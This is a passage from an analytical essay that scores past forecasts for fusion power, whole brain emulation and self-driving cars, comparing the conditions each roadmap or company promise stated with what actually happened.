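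Ten years later the Department of Energy (DOE) asked a panel led by Guyford Stever, a former presidential science adviser, to review the programme. The panel recommended 2025 as the date for a demonstration reactor. It assumed that the yearly budget would rise from $318 million in 1990 to $620 million in 1996, and that a new American machine, the Compact Ignition Tokamak, would be built in the early 1990s. DOE cancelled the machine, and the 1996 budget was $244 million.

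With that budget, Congress also told DOE to stop working to a schedule and concentrate on the science. DOE closed TFTR in 1997. The next year it withdrew from ITER, a much larger tokamak that several countries were designing together, though it rejoined in 2003. In 1999 the White House official who examined the fusion budget told researchers that "we see fusion as a science program and not an energy technology program". The American roadmap that Dean described in 2004 had no dates.

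### The case for blaming the budget

In March 1990 eight leaders of laboratories and companies, including Dean, wrote that the 1976 plan "was not funded". They estimated that the country had spent about $11 billion of the $36 billion it needed, in 1990 dollars. *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990) proposed a new date of 2020 if yearly budgets reached $600 million by the mid-1990s.

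Baldwin and colleagues had good evidence that funding had produced progress. The gain of the best tokamaks had risen more than 10,000-fold since ERDA's plan, mostly on machines that governments had paid for before the cuts. The estimated cost of finishing the work had also fallen. It was about $33 billion in 1976, in 1990 dollars, and the United States then spent about $8 billion. That should have left $25 billion, but Baldwin and colleagues thought $18 billion would be enough. Most of the saving came from a simpler plan and from sharing the cost of ITER with other countries, though there was no sign yet of an overrun. Baldwin and colleagues were also asking for money, so they had reason to keep the estimate low.

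By the plan's own numbers, too, nobody should have expected a reactor by now. From 1978 to 2000 the United States spent about $4.7 billion in 1978 dollars, which left $10.8 billion of Logic III's total. At the 2000 rate, spending the rest would have taken more than a century. Even that understates the time needed, because much of a small budget goes on keeping laboratories open.

On this reading, the planners correctly warned that a programme without growing funds might never produce a reactor. The programme has not produced one so far.

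But the programme would also have no reactor by now if fusion were much harder than its planners believed. Technical difficulty may also have helped cause the funding cuts by slowing progress. Rowberg suggests that support in Congress weakened in the late 1980s partly because members realised that a commercial plant was still several decades away. Cheap oil and pressure on the federal budget contributed too, and it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

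### Dates that slipped while budgets rose

The years before the cuts can help separate the explanations. *Fusion* (1979), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviewed the programme's earlier promises. In the 1950s researchers predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years. In 1970 officials told Congress that they would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. In 1973 they were slightly ahead of schedule and expected breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 they expected it in the mid-1980s.

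A lack of money cannot explain the last of these slips. Between 1974 and 1979 the government spent nearly one and a half times as much on fusion as in the previous 23 years, yet the expected date for breakeven moved back by more than five years. GAO warned that parts of the work were still basic research, so it was premature to assume that anyone had identified all the problems.

TFTR is a better test, because Congress approved it, paid for it and let it run for 15 years. ERDA planned to finish it in mid-1981 for $228 million. By 1979 the planned date had slipped to March 1982, and the machine produced its first plasma in December 1982. A delay of 18 months is fairly small for the largest machine the programme had built.

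ERDA's objectives for TFTR called for a plasma at 5 to 10 kiloelectronvolts, or roughly 60 to 120 million degrees, and researchers later reached 300 million. The objectives did not include breakeven, but by 1979 officials were telling GAO that the machine should reach it, and a House committee repeated this two years later. Researchers did not put tritium into TFTR until December 1993, after several postponements, and it never reached breakeven. Its best result, in 1994, was 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating, a gain of roughly 0.27.

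Europe's equivalent, the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, reached a gain of about 0.67 in 1997. Japan's JT-60 never used tritium. Its researchers calculated that their best plasma would have passed breakeven if it had, but similar calculations had overestimated TFTR's gain, putting it at about 0.5 in 1988. Dean writes that all three machines achieved conditions "approximating" breakeven, which is generous to TFTR, since its best gain was just over a quarter of breakeven.

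The main reason for the shortfall was that a plasma loses its heat faster when researchers heat it harder, as several laboratories found in the early 1980s. The time a plasma holds its energy is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the heating power, so doubling the power raises the stored energy by only about 40%. In 1982 a German team discovered a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled how long the plasma held its energy, and later designs, including ITER's, depend on this method.

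ERDA's planners had listed this kind of uncertainty among their main problems, noting that theory predicted a significant change in heat losses at higher temperatures and that nobody had yet tested this prediction. They were also about right on the size of a reactor. They expected a plasma 2 to 4 metres in radius with a current of about 10 million amperes, and ITER's plasma is designed to have a radius of 2 metres and a current of 15 million amperes.

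But their schedule allowed no time to respond to the discovery. Under Logic III, engineers would have started on the 1985 machine in 1979, before anyone had measured the effect properly. They would probably have built it too small to ignite, or stopped to redesign it. The plan allowed six years for such a machine, so one failed step could have delayed the programme by about that long. This judgement is about events that did not happen, so it can't count as a score, but it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what Congress should have spent.

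### Two large projects with large budgets

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses lasers instead of magnets. It fires 192 beams at a capsule containing a pellet of fuel, compressing the pellet so that it fuses before it can fly apart. Because the experiments also help scientists maintain nuclear weapons, DOE funded them from the defence side of its budget, and it continued to do so while the magnetic fusion programme shrank.

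Forecasts for laser fusion were no better. According to GAO, officials said in 1975 that they would reach breakeven in fiscal year 1978, and a few years later they expected it between 1984 and 1988. In 2004 researchers aimed to ignite a pellet at NIF around 2010. NIF opened in 2009, more than five years late and at about three times its original cost. A dedicated ignition campaign ended in 2012 without success, mainly because the pellets did not compress as evenly as computer models had predicted. NIF did not achieve ignition until December 5, 2022, when a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light.

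The forecast for 2010 was about 12 years too early, and nearly all of that was response error, because the project was funded. Even the successful shot was far from generating net power, since the lasers drew around 300 megajoules from the grid.

When ITER's seven members signed the agreement in 2006 to build it in southern France, they expected a first plasma in 2016. After several revisions, the schedule that ITER's managers presented in 2024 has research operations starting in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039. The 2034 date is not quite comparable with the 2016 one, because the managers have replaced a brief early test with a start on a more complete machine.

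Costs have risen as well. ERDA had allowed $800 million (about $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars) for an experimental reactor that would produce net electricity. The first full design for ITER, which would not produce any, was estimated to cost $4.9 billion in 1989. The partners later halved the planned fusion power to save money. *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reported that in October 2025 the EU's auditors put Europe's share at €25.8 billion, up by €4.2 billion. Europe pays a little under half of the construction costs.

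Most of ITER's delay has little to do with plasma physics. Each member makes its share of the parts at home so that its own companies gain experience, and some of the largest parts arrived with defects that engineers had to repair. A single country with a firm budget might have avoided much of this. But ITER's engineers have had most of the money they asked for and are still nearly two decades late. ERDA's planners allowed six or seven years for each of the large machines after TFTR, and it is hard to see why those machines would have gone so much more smoothly than ITER.

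### Counting the rest of the world

The United States was one of several countries paying for fusion research. In 1976 ERDA estimated that the United States accounted for about a third of the world's effort, measured in years of work. By 2000 the programmes in Japan and the European Union were each well established and, according to Rowberg, considerably larger than the American one.

This gives a rough limit on how much of the delay a lack of money can explain. If world spending was three times American spending, it came to about $13.6 billion between 1978 and 1998 and passed Logic III's total of $15.5 billion by about 2005. The true date was probably earlier, since the American share was shrinking. If all that money had been as useful as money spent under ERDA's plan, a demonstration reactor should have been running for about 20 years.

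The money spent on fusion worldwide was less useful than the same amount would have been in a single programme. The Americans, Europeans and Japanese each built a large tokamak of the same generation, and nobody built one of the next generation until ITER. Building three tokamaks of different sizes would have advanced the schedule more. Person-years of work are also a poor guide to budgets, since Soviet scientists earned far less than American ones.

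The budget could explain nearly all of the delay if only American money counts, or quite a small part if all the world's money does. The funded machines suggest a share somewhere in between. With Logic III's budget, the United States would very likely have had an experimental reactor decades before ITER, but it would probably have missed the 1998 target by ten years or more. Readers who blame ITER's delays mainly on its international structure could reasonably estimate a smaller miss.

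### Promises in late 2026

ITER is now going better. Workers installed the seventh of the nine large modules that form its plasma chamber on November 25–26, 2026, and the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that the sixth had gone in almost six months early. That is relative to the latest schedule, and, as with the genome project's "All Goals Achieved", the comparison would look much worse against the first one.

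In October 2025 DOE published a new fusion roadmap, which aims to help private companies bring fusion power to the grid by the mid-2030s. It describes the test facilities that companies will need, but commits no specific sum and leaves funding to future Congresses. That makes it much harder to score than the 1976 plan. If there is no fusion power in 2036, officials could blame inadequate funding, and the roadmap would offer no figure to check that claim against.

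The European Commission's strategy of December 2, 2026 gives 2034 as the date for having rules, finance and suppliers in place so that companies can build the first commercial plants. Feore points out that 2034 is not a target for producing electricity. France had announced its own ten-year strategy two weeks earlier.

Private companies have been bolder. These are some of the best-known promises, not a complete count.

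| Company and year of promise | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin, 2014 | A prototype reactor within five years and a usable product within ten | Neither appeared |
| Helion, 2021 | Net electricity from its Polaris machine in 2024 | Missed |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2021 | Net energy from its SPARC tokamak in 2025 | Missed; the machine was unfinished |
| Helion, 2023 | Electricity for Microsoft from 2028 | Not yet due |

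Helion and Commonwealth both raised very large sums in 2021, so lack of money is a weak excuse for their missed targets. Their delays are still short compared with those of the public programmes, and both companies have kept building. Lockheed Martin published little about its budget or results, so outsiders cannot tell what went wrong.

Helion's promise to Microsoft will be the most interesting to score, because it has a customer, a contract and a plant already under construction in Washington state. In June 2026 the company raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion and was still aiming for 2028, according to Tech Times' *Helion Raises $465 Million at $15.5 Billion* (2026). By September it was hedging about when it would sell electricity, Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. A week later investors brought the round to $500 million, despite the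 uncertainty that Stiffler (2026) described in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*. Their decision may be rational even if they doubt the date, because a company that delivers fusion power in 2033 could still be worth a great deal. The investment is therefore weak evidence of whether they believe it.

### Answers to the four questions

| Question | Demonstration reactor | Funded machines |
|---|---|---|
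| What was the condition? | $15.5 billion in 1978 dollars for 1998, with adequate physics results; a budget of $620 million by 1996 for the 1990 panel's date of 2025 | Money for construction and operation |
| Did it hold? | No: the programme got 29% of the first sum, and the 1996 budget was 39% of the second | Largely |
| Did the outcome arrive on time? | No, and it had not arrived by late 2026 | TFTR started 18 months late and missed breakeven; NIF ignited a pellet 12 years late; ITER is about 18 years behind |
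| Was the stated link right? | Called off | Too optimistic in each case |

Logic I is the only part of the 1976 plan whose condition arguably held. The plan stated that a reactor "might never be built" at that pace, and none has been. It deserves credit for including this warning alongside the dates its writers wanted, which few roadmaps do. But the warning is little evidence of forecasting skill, because a statement that something might never happen is compatible with any result.

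## A roadmap without a programme: whole brain emulation

A whole brain emulation would be a computer model of one particular brain, accurate enough to behave as the original would. To make one, researchers would preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices, scan them under microscopes, work out from the images how the cells connect and respond, and run the resulting model. Nobody has yet done this for any animal, even a worm. The best-known plan is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford.

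*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* never had a budget, unlike the fusion plan, whose budget Congress cut. It also did not estimate what the whole effort would cost. Most of its dates are about computers. The cautious ones have been accurate so far, but the optimistic ones were far off. It gave hardly any dates for learning what brain cells do, and the field is now held back by not knowing this.

### What has to be true

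Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that only has to produce the right results, and "emulation" for one that also has to reproduce the processes inside the brain that cause them.

Sandberg and Bostrom are unusually open about their assumptions. One is that a computer can calculate all the brain activity that matters for behaviour. Another is that researchers can copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they know its parts and how each part affects the others. The most important assumption is "scale separation", which means that below some size the details stop mattering. Computers have this property, so a programmer can predict what one will do without following every electron inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains lack it.

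The roadmap's milestones begin with small systems. They include a complete inventory of a nervous system, covering the electrical behaviour of its cells as well as their connections. Later milestones are emulations of a worm, an insect or snail that can learn, a mouse or rat, a larger mammal and finally a human. None of the milestones has a date.

### Eleven levels of detail

The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much of the brain's detail it must simulate. The roadmap describes eleven levels of detail, from large modules of the brain down to quantum physics. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that level 4, 5 or 6 would be enough.

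The table shows the roadmap's projected dates for when $1 million would buy enough processing power to run a human brain at normal speed. The cautious dates come from extending the price trend of ordinary computers, where a dollar bought ten times as much processing power every 6.4 years. The optimistic dates come from extending a supercomputer trend, with a tenfold gain every 3.7 years.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Cautious date | Optimistic date |
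|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Each neuron and when it fires | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

With $1 billion instead, the cautious dates move forward by 19 years and the optimistic ones by 11.

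The roadmap's level 4 figure seems to be ten times too low. The assumed 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations for each and 1,000 updates a second multiply to 10¹⁹, but the printed figure is 10¹⁸. Correcting this would make the level 4 dates four to six years later.

Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that if level 5 is enough, human emulations "should be possible before mid-century", and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. A reader could easily mistake this for a forecast of emulation itself, but it comes at the end of their chapter on computers and assumes that the other problems have already been solved. Even the hardware forecast requires either the optimistic trend or a very large budget, because the cautious date for level 5 is 2068 with $1 million and 2049 with $1 billion.

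The roadmap's only dated claim about scanning is that an electron microscope with 1,000 beams, each recording a million pixels a second, "appears reachable within the next ten years". A thousand such microscopes could image a human brain in less than four years. Sandberg and Bostrom give no date for turning the images into a working model. They explain that the technologies needed only for emulation are the hardest to forecast, because few people work on them and there is little outside demand.

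### A spread of dates

Sandberg (2014) combined the conditions in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. The model drew random values for the things Sandberg was unsure about, calculated the result, and repeated this 100,000 times.

Each run draws a level of detail (usually close to level 5), a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing. These determine when the project can afford its hardware. The run also draws a year within the next three decades when serious work on scanning starts, and a period of around ten years for it to succeed. Neuroscientists get a separate and much more variable period to learn how to turn scans into models. The emulation arrives when everything is ready:

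arrival = the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates.

Suppose a run gives 2058 for the hardware, 2042 for scanning and 2055 for neuroscience. The emulation then arrives in 2058, because it needs all three. It would arrive much earlier only if all three came early, but a long enough delay in any one of them would postpone it.

In the runs that succeeded, the median arrival date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last condition to be ready in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

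The median date of 2064 excludes the 20% of runs in which computers stopped improving before they were good enough for emulation. Counting all runs, the model gives a 40% chance of emulation by 2064. That figure assumes that emulation is possible, and Sandberg says nobody can estimate the probability that it is.

In *Computing cost floor soon*, Robin Hanson objected to the assumption that computing costs will soon reach a permanent floor. A later version of Sandberg's paper includes a variant without this floor. Surprisingly, its median is 2115, half a century later than with the floor, because the new curve follows the slow long-run trend in computer prices and not the faster one since 2000. The choice between two reasonable-looking curves therefore matters more than the width of the published range. Sandberg describes the inputs as "the author's own guesses". The model is useful for showing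 how the conditions interact, but its dates are no more reliable than those guesses.

### Computers are roughly on schedule

The cautious trend implies that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second in about 2023. Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, passed that speed in 2022.

The optimistic trend implies 2008 for the same purchase, which was at least 14 years too early. The trend was already wrong when the roadmap appeared. It implies that $1 million would buy 10¹⁵ operations a second in 2008, but a footnote in the roadmap mentions Roadrunner, a new machine that had just reached roughly this speed and had cost more than $100 million.

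The roadmap's memory forecast was also too optimistic. It predicted that $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes needed for level 4 by 2019. Memory chips cost roughly $3 to $5 a gigabyte that year, so that much memory would have cost $24–40 million. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that memory capacity and the speed of moving data between chips now limit large simulations most, whereas the roadmap treated processing as the more serious problem.

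They estimate that a human-scale model needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second, which matches the corrected level 4 figure from 2008. The project's leader writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) that this would take about 20,000 graphics processors. The largest AI data centres have many more.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have already run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. In 2024 they used 14,000 processors to simulate about five minutes of activity at 1/120 of normal speed. But they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and MRI is far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only 600 connections, perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The simulation showed that computers can run a model of this size, but it did not copy anyone's brain.

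### Wiring diagrams from dead brains

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. Biologists had one in 1986 for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and they have since completed nine more for that species. The first connectome of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons, came in 2024. In September 2026 researchers published a male fly's connectome, which covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. It has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*.

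Work on mammals is far behind. The largest detailed reconstruction from a mouse is a cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of its brain. The largest from a human is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of the brain.

Schons estimates that reconstructing the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and that recent projects on small animals have cost about $100 per neuron. This 165-fold fall took four decades, whereas the cost of sequencing a human genome fell 10,000-fold in 10 to 15 years. To map a whole brain for around $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human.

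Most of the money goes on proofreading, in which people check the software's tracing of each cell. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, and a mouse neuron can take 40 hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust put the cost of a mouse connectome at $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Google has since released software that cuts proofreading by a factor of about 80. If it works as well across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $90–260 million, and the total would be in the hundreds of millions.

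As with chips, the 2008 forecast for microscopes was more accurate about overall performance than about design. By the mid-2010s the German company Zeiss was selling a microscope with 61 beams rather than the predicted 1,000. Each beam was about 20 times faster than the roadmap had assumed, so the maximum speed was slightly higher than forecast, though laboratories usually got much lower speeds.

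### What living neurons do

A connectome gives the number of connections between each pair of neurons. It leaves out how strong each connection is, how long signals take to cross it, and how each cell responds to the signals it receives, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Researchers therefore also need recordings from living animals to adjust a model until its neurons fire as the real ones do.

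No one has recorded a whole brain of any species at the level of single neurons. The best recordings cover about half the neurons in a worm that is held still, and less than a third in one that is crawling. In young zebrafish, researchers have recorded about 80% of the brain. In mice, they can record about a million of the 70 million neurons roughly 20 times a second, which is a tenth of the rate Schons thinks necessary.

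The worm is strong evidence that computing power is not the obstacle. A single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. Researchers have had both the map and the computer for about forty years, but they still cannot emulate a worm. In its summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier. This seems right for small animals. For humans, hardware could still be the last condition to be met, because a level 5 emulation would need about 1,000 times more computing power than the current estimate.

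### The virtual flies of 2026

In March 2026 the American start-up Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, cleans its antennae and eats. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body.

Eon Systems' own description, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. It reports that the company's engineers combined existing models of the brain, the visual system and the body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual senses to the brain model and reads the activity of a few neurons that normally send commands to the body. The engineers chose by hand how strongly these neurons affect variables such as turning speed. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, then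 moves the legs. The virtual fly's vision has little effect on its behaviour, and the model largely lacks learning, hunger and hormones.

This does not reach the 2008 milestone for an insect, which requires learning. It also falls short of the minimum set by Zanichelli and colleagues, who require a model to include different types of cell, because the main brain model gives every neuron the same electrical properties. Its success with feeding and grooming still suggests that wiring alone determines a good deal of simple behaviour.

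Models are getting better at linking brain to body. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports that in November 2026 researchers from the Janelia campus in Virginia presented a model that connects each of a fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it. When they prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed patterns of activity similar to those in living flies. This is better evidence than a realistic-looking walk, because it compares the model's neural activity with the animal's. But it covers only one of the fly's behaviours, walking.

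### The programme that did get money

In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told a conference in Oxford that he could build a simulated human brain within ten years. He already led the Blue Brain Project, which was building detailed models of small pieces of rat brain. In 2013 the European Commission chose his proposal for a much larger project, the Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about €1.2 billion over ten years.

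The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management. In early 2015 the project's board dissolved the three-person committee through which Markram ran it, and a mediator's report largely supported the critics. The project then concentrated on shared databases, brain atlases and software. By the time it ended in September 2023, it had received about €600 million and produced useful tools, but it had not simulated a human brain.

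Most of the error in Markram's forecast was response error. He got half the money and lost control after less than two years, which makes the forecast harder to score. But in October 2015, six years after the forecast, he and his colleagues published their most detailed result, a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a young rat. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. Twice the money would not have closed that gap by 2019, or by 2023 if the ten years start with the European funding, because nobody had the wiring diagram or the recordings that a human model would need, and no laboratory could have bought them.

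Sandberg and Bostrom had no laboratory to fund, and they gave no date for a finished emulation. Markram was seeking support for his own programme and promised a finished emulation in ten years. Two cases are weak evidence, but the difference is what one would expect if needing money leads people to predict earlier dates.

### Can a list of requirements be wrong?

A roadmap with few dates avoids most ways to fail, but it can still omit a requirement, include an unnecessary one, or misjudge which will be hardest.

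In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom partly misjudged the importance of recording living brains. The three main capabilities they listed were scanning, interpreting the scans and running the model. Zanichelli and colleagues also list three, but one of theirs is recording. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped researchers could work out what a neuron does from its appearance under a microscope. To their credit, they called this one of their main uncertainties and suggested how to test it, but it remains unresolved.

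*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* was less successful at predicting what would cause delays. It predicted that large simulations would most likely have to wait for computing power and for money to build scanning facilities. Hardware was also the most common cause of delay in Sandberg's 2014 model. So far, a lack of biological data has caused more delay.

Some of the roadmap's claims are hard to test. The roadmap said that there did not appear to be any obstacles to "attempting" to emulate an invertebrate in 2008. That statement is still true even though every attempt since has failed, because it was only about attempting. Scale separation is testable in principle, because researchers could compare models of the same small brain at different levels of detail. But a failed model would not refute it, since its defenders could always say that the model needed slightly more detail.

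It was honest to leave out dates that nobody could estimate. Unfortunately, this means the roadmap's most precise numbers concern computers, which were the easiest part to forecast and have not been the main obstacle. "Before mid-century" is the least useful part of the roadmap for predicting when an emulation will arrive, though it may be the only part some readers remember.

### Answers to the four questions

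| Question | Computing in the 2008 roadmap | Emulation in the 2008 roadmap | Markram's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the condition? | Computer prices keep falling at past rates | Scale separation, successful scanning and neuroscience, and funding with no sum named | Funding; he later proposed about €1.2 billion |
| Did it hold? | Yes on the cautious trend, no on the optimistic one | No large programme followed, and scale separation is untested | About half the money came, from 2013 |
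| Did the outcome arrive on time? | Yes for level 4 with $1 billion, using the printed figure | The human date is not due; the worm and insect milestones have no dates and nobody has reached them | No |
| Was the stated link right? | Yes for the cautious trend so far | Cannot be scored yet | Much too optimistic |

A newer forecast will be easier to check than the 2008 roadmap because it specifies an animal, a sum of money and a deadline of about 2034. Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or similar animal in three to eight years, given around $100 million. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he allows for another 20 to 50 years in the human case. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave the same three to eight years in May 2026, but one of its scientists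 helped write the 2025 report, so its estimate is not independent. The report's summary also tells potential funders that they can have "outsized impact", which is a reason for some caution about the dates.

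## Deployment records: self-driving cars

Self-driving cars received the funding that whole brain emulation lacked. General Motors alone spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise, and in February 2026 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, raised $16 billion in a single funding round. Even so, companies missed most of the target dates they announced between 2012 and 2020.

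A driverless taxi service opened to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, but a car that can drive itself anywhere still does not exist in late 2026. Forecasters often used "self-driving" or "fully autonomous" for both, so whether their forecasts were right depends heavily on which one they meant.

### Levels and operating domains

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides automation into six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving, and at levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering and speed while the driver keeps watching the road. At level 3 the system does all the driving in the conditions it was designed for, but a person must take over when it asks, as *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving* explains. If nobody responds, a level 4 system handles the situation itself, usually by bringing the car to a safe stop. A level 5 system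 can do the same on every road and in all conditions.

A system's operating domain (engineers call it the "operational design domain") is the set of conditions it was designed for, including the types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A domain can be as small as one fixed route at low speed, in mild weather and daylight. Every system from level 1 to level 4 has a domain, but level 5 has none.

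The level is therefore a poor measure of how hard the driving is. A car that parks itself in a garage and a driverless taxi that crosses San Francisco at night are both level 4. In 2022 German regulators approved driverless parking in one garage at Stuttgart airport. This technically fulfilled a forecast of "level 4 in Europe by 2025", though few people would care about a forecast met in that way.

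Level 3 is also less impressive than it sounds because the systems work only in small domains. Audi's Traffic Jam Pilot was meant to work only below 37 miles per hour, on roads with a barrier between the two directions and no traffic lights, according to TWICE, a trade magazine. Audi gave up on it in 2020. Mercedes sold a level 3 system, but *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) reports a test in which it needed another car in front. It also handed control back to the driver before roadworks, and as soon as it detected a wet road, cold or glare.

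### How the European dates moved

The formal roadmaps came mainly from ERTRAC, a European advisory council of carmakers, researchers and public authorities. Its *Automated Driving Roadmap* (2015) showed dates as bars on charts and gave no likelihoods, though ERTRAC promised them for later versions. The clearest predicted years from this period are in other documents. The European Commission's *STRIA Roadmap 2019 Connected and Automated Transport* (2019) summarises the milestones of EPoSS, an industry group for smart electronics. *Vehicle fleet penetrations and ODD coverage of NRA-relevant automation functions* (Aigner, Kulmala and Ulrich, 2019), a study for Europe's road authorities, bases its years mostly on the 2017 edition of ERTRAC's roadmap.

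| Roadmap | Motorways | Cities |
|---|---|---|
| EPoSS, 2015 | Level 3 in traffic jams in 2020; high and full automation in 2025 | Self-driving cars in 2030 |
| ERTRAC, 2015 | Level 3 in production by 2025 | Level 4 or 5 public transport in production by 2025 |
| Aigner and colleagues, from ERTRAC 2017 | Level 3 on sale in 2021, level 4 in 2023 | Driverless taxis between 2025 and 2032 |
| ERTRAC, 2019 | Levels 3 and 4 technically ready during the 2020s | Level 4 technically ready during the 2020s |
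| ERTRAC, 2022 | Levels 3 and 4 possible by 2030, depending on regulation | Restricted uses by 2030, such as dedicated routes |

Between 2015 and 2022, the target date for automated driving in cities slipped by about five years and the goal became smaller. ERTRAC's *Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility Roadmap* (2022) added horizons of 2040 and 2050, and forecast that even in 2050 automated vehicles would have limits beyond which a person might need to drive. Joost Vantomme, who works on European transport policy, told Intertraffic that people first expected driverless vehicles in 2010, then in 2020, and now expect them in 2030 or perhaps 2035.

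The meaning of the dates also changed. In 2015 the bars showed "deployment paths" that ended in industrial production. ERTRAC's *Connected Automated Driving Roadmap* (2019) called them "development paths" and defined the dates as "ready from a technology perspective". This required at least a prototype demonstrated in its working environment, so a single test car could meet a date. Anyone who compares the two charts without reading the text will therefore underestimate how far the forecasts slipped.

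### Conditions without thresholds

All the editions listed conditions. The 2015 roadmap called for new laws on testing and sale, common procedures for proving safety, clarity about what roads and digital maps would need to provide, and factories able to mass-produce the sensors. ERTRAC (2017) described 11 challenges that Europe had to tackle "for automation to become a reality". The lists are sensible but contain hardly any figures or thresholds, so nobody can say exactly when a condition was met. The main exception is research funding. The 2015 edition recommended, for example, a €15 million project on safe automation and a €20–30 million project on large trials of level 3.

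The EU's research programme provided money, and ERTRAC reported in 2019 that the total should reach about €300 million by 2020. The law changed in stages. A United Nations regulation allowed level 3 automation on motorways at up to 60 km/h from 2021 and up to 130 km/h from 2023. Germany passed a law for level 4 in 2021, but a year later ERTRAC still found international rules for level 4 "almost completely missing".

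Level 3 motorway driving is a fair test because its legal condition was met. ERTRAC had described a system that would drive at up to 130 km/h from entrance to exit, including overtaking. Mercedes began selling its system in Germany in 2022 with a limit of 60 km/h, which it raised to 95 km/h in 2025. BMW had told reporters that it was delaying its launch until its system worked at 130 km/h, and planned to deliver it in 2021. The system it launched in 2024 worked up to 60 km/h. In early 2026 Mercedes left level 3 out of its updated S-Class after weak demand.

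Engineers also got the order wrong. According to the preface of *Road Vehicle Automation*, a book series that grew out of a 2013 symposium, experts at the time expected level 3 on motorways to come first and regarded level 4 or 5 in cities as "pure utopia". ERTRAC's 2017 launch slides still put motorways before cities. Instead, driverless taxis in cities became a business while level 3 on motorways remained a rare and expensive option. Motorways are simpler to drive on, but a taxi company can choose its streets, maintain its own cars and spread the cost of the sensors over many passengers.

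### What companies promised

The table lists some of the best-known company promises. It is not a random sample, and journalists probably remember bold promises better than cautious ones.

| Who and when | Wording | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | "count on one hand the number of years until ordinary people can experience this" | None | Rides with a safety driver in 2017, driverless ones for the public in 2020 |
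| Nissan, 2013 | "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive in multiple vehicles by the year 2020" | None | Level 2 only |
| Ford, August 2016 | "fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | None | Missed; Ford closed the project in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars to provide "the majority of Lyft rides within five years" | None | Missed |
| Tesla, October 2016 | Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 "without the need for a single touch" | None | Missed |
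| General Motors, November 2017 | "in large scale, in the most complex environments, in 2019" | Progress continues at its "current rate" | Missed; public rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | "autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | Regulatory approval, at least somewhere | Missed; Austin in 2025 |

Five of the seven statements included no condition, so they are easy to score. Ford spoke of an "intent", which is closer to a target than a prediction, but it gave investors a year and a type of vehicle.

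Tesla's 2019 condition was separate from its forecast, and it was met. A 2017 Texas law let companies run driverless cars without a special permit, so Tesla could have started there in 2020 if its cars had been ready. General Motors' condition was nearly the same as its forecast.

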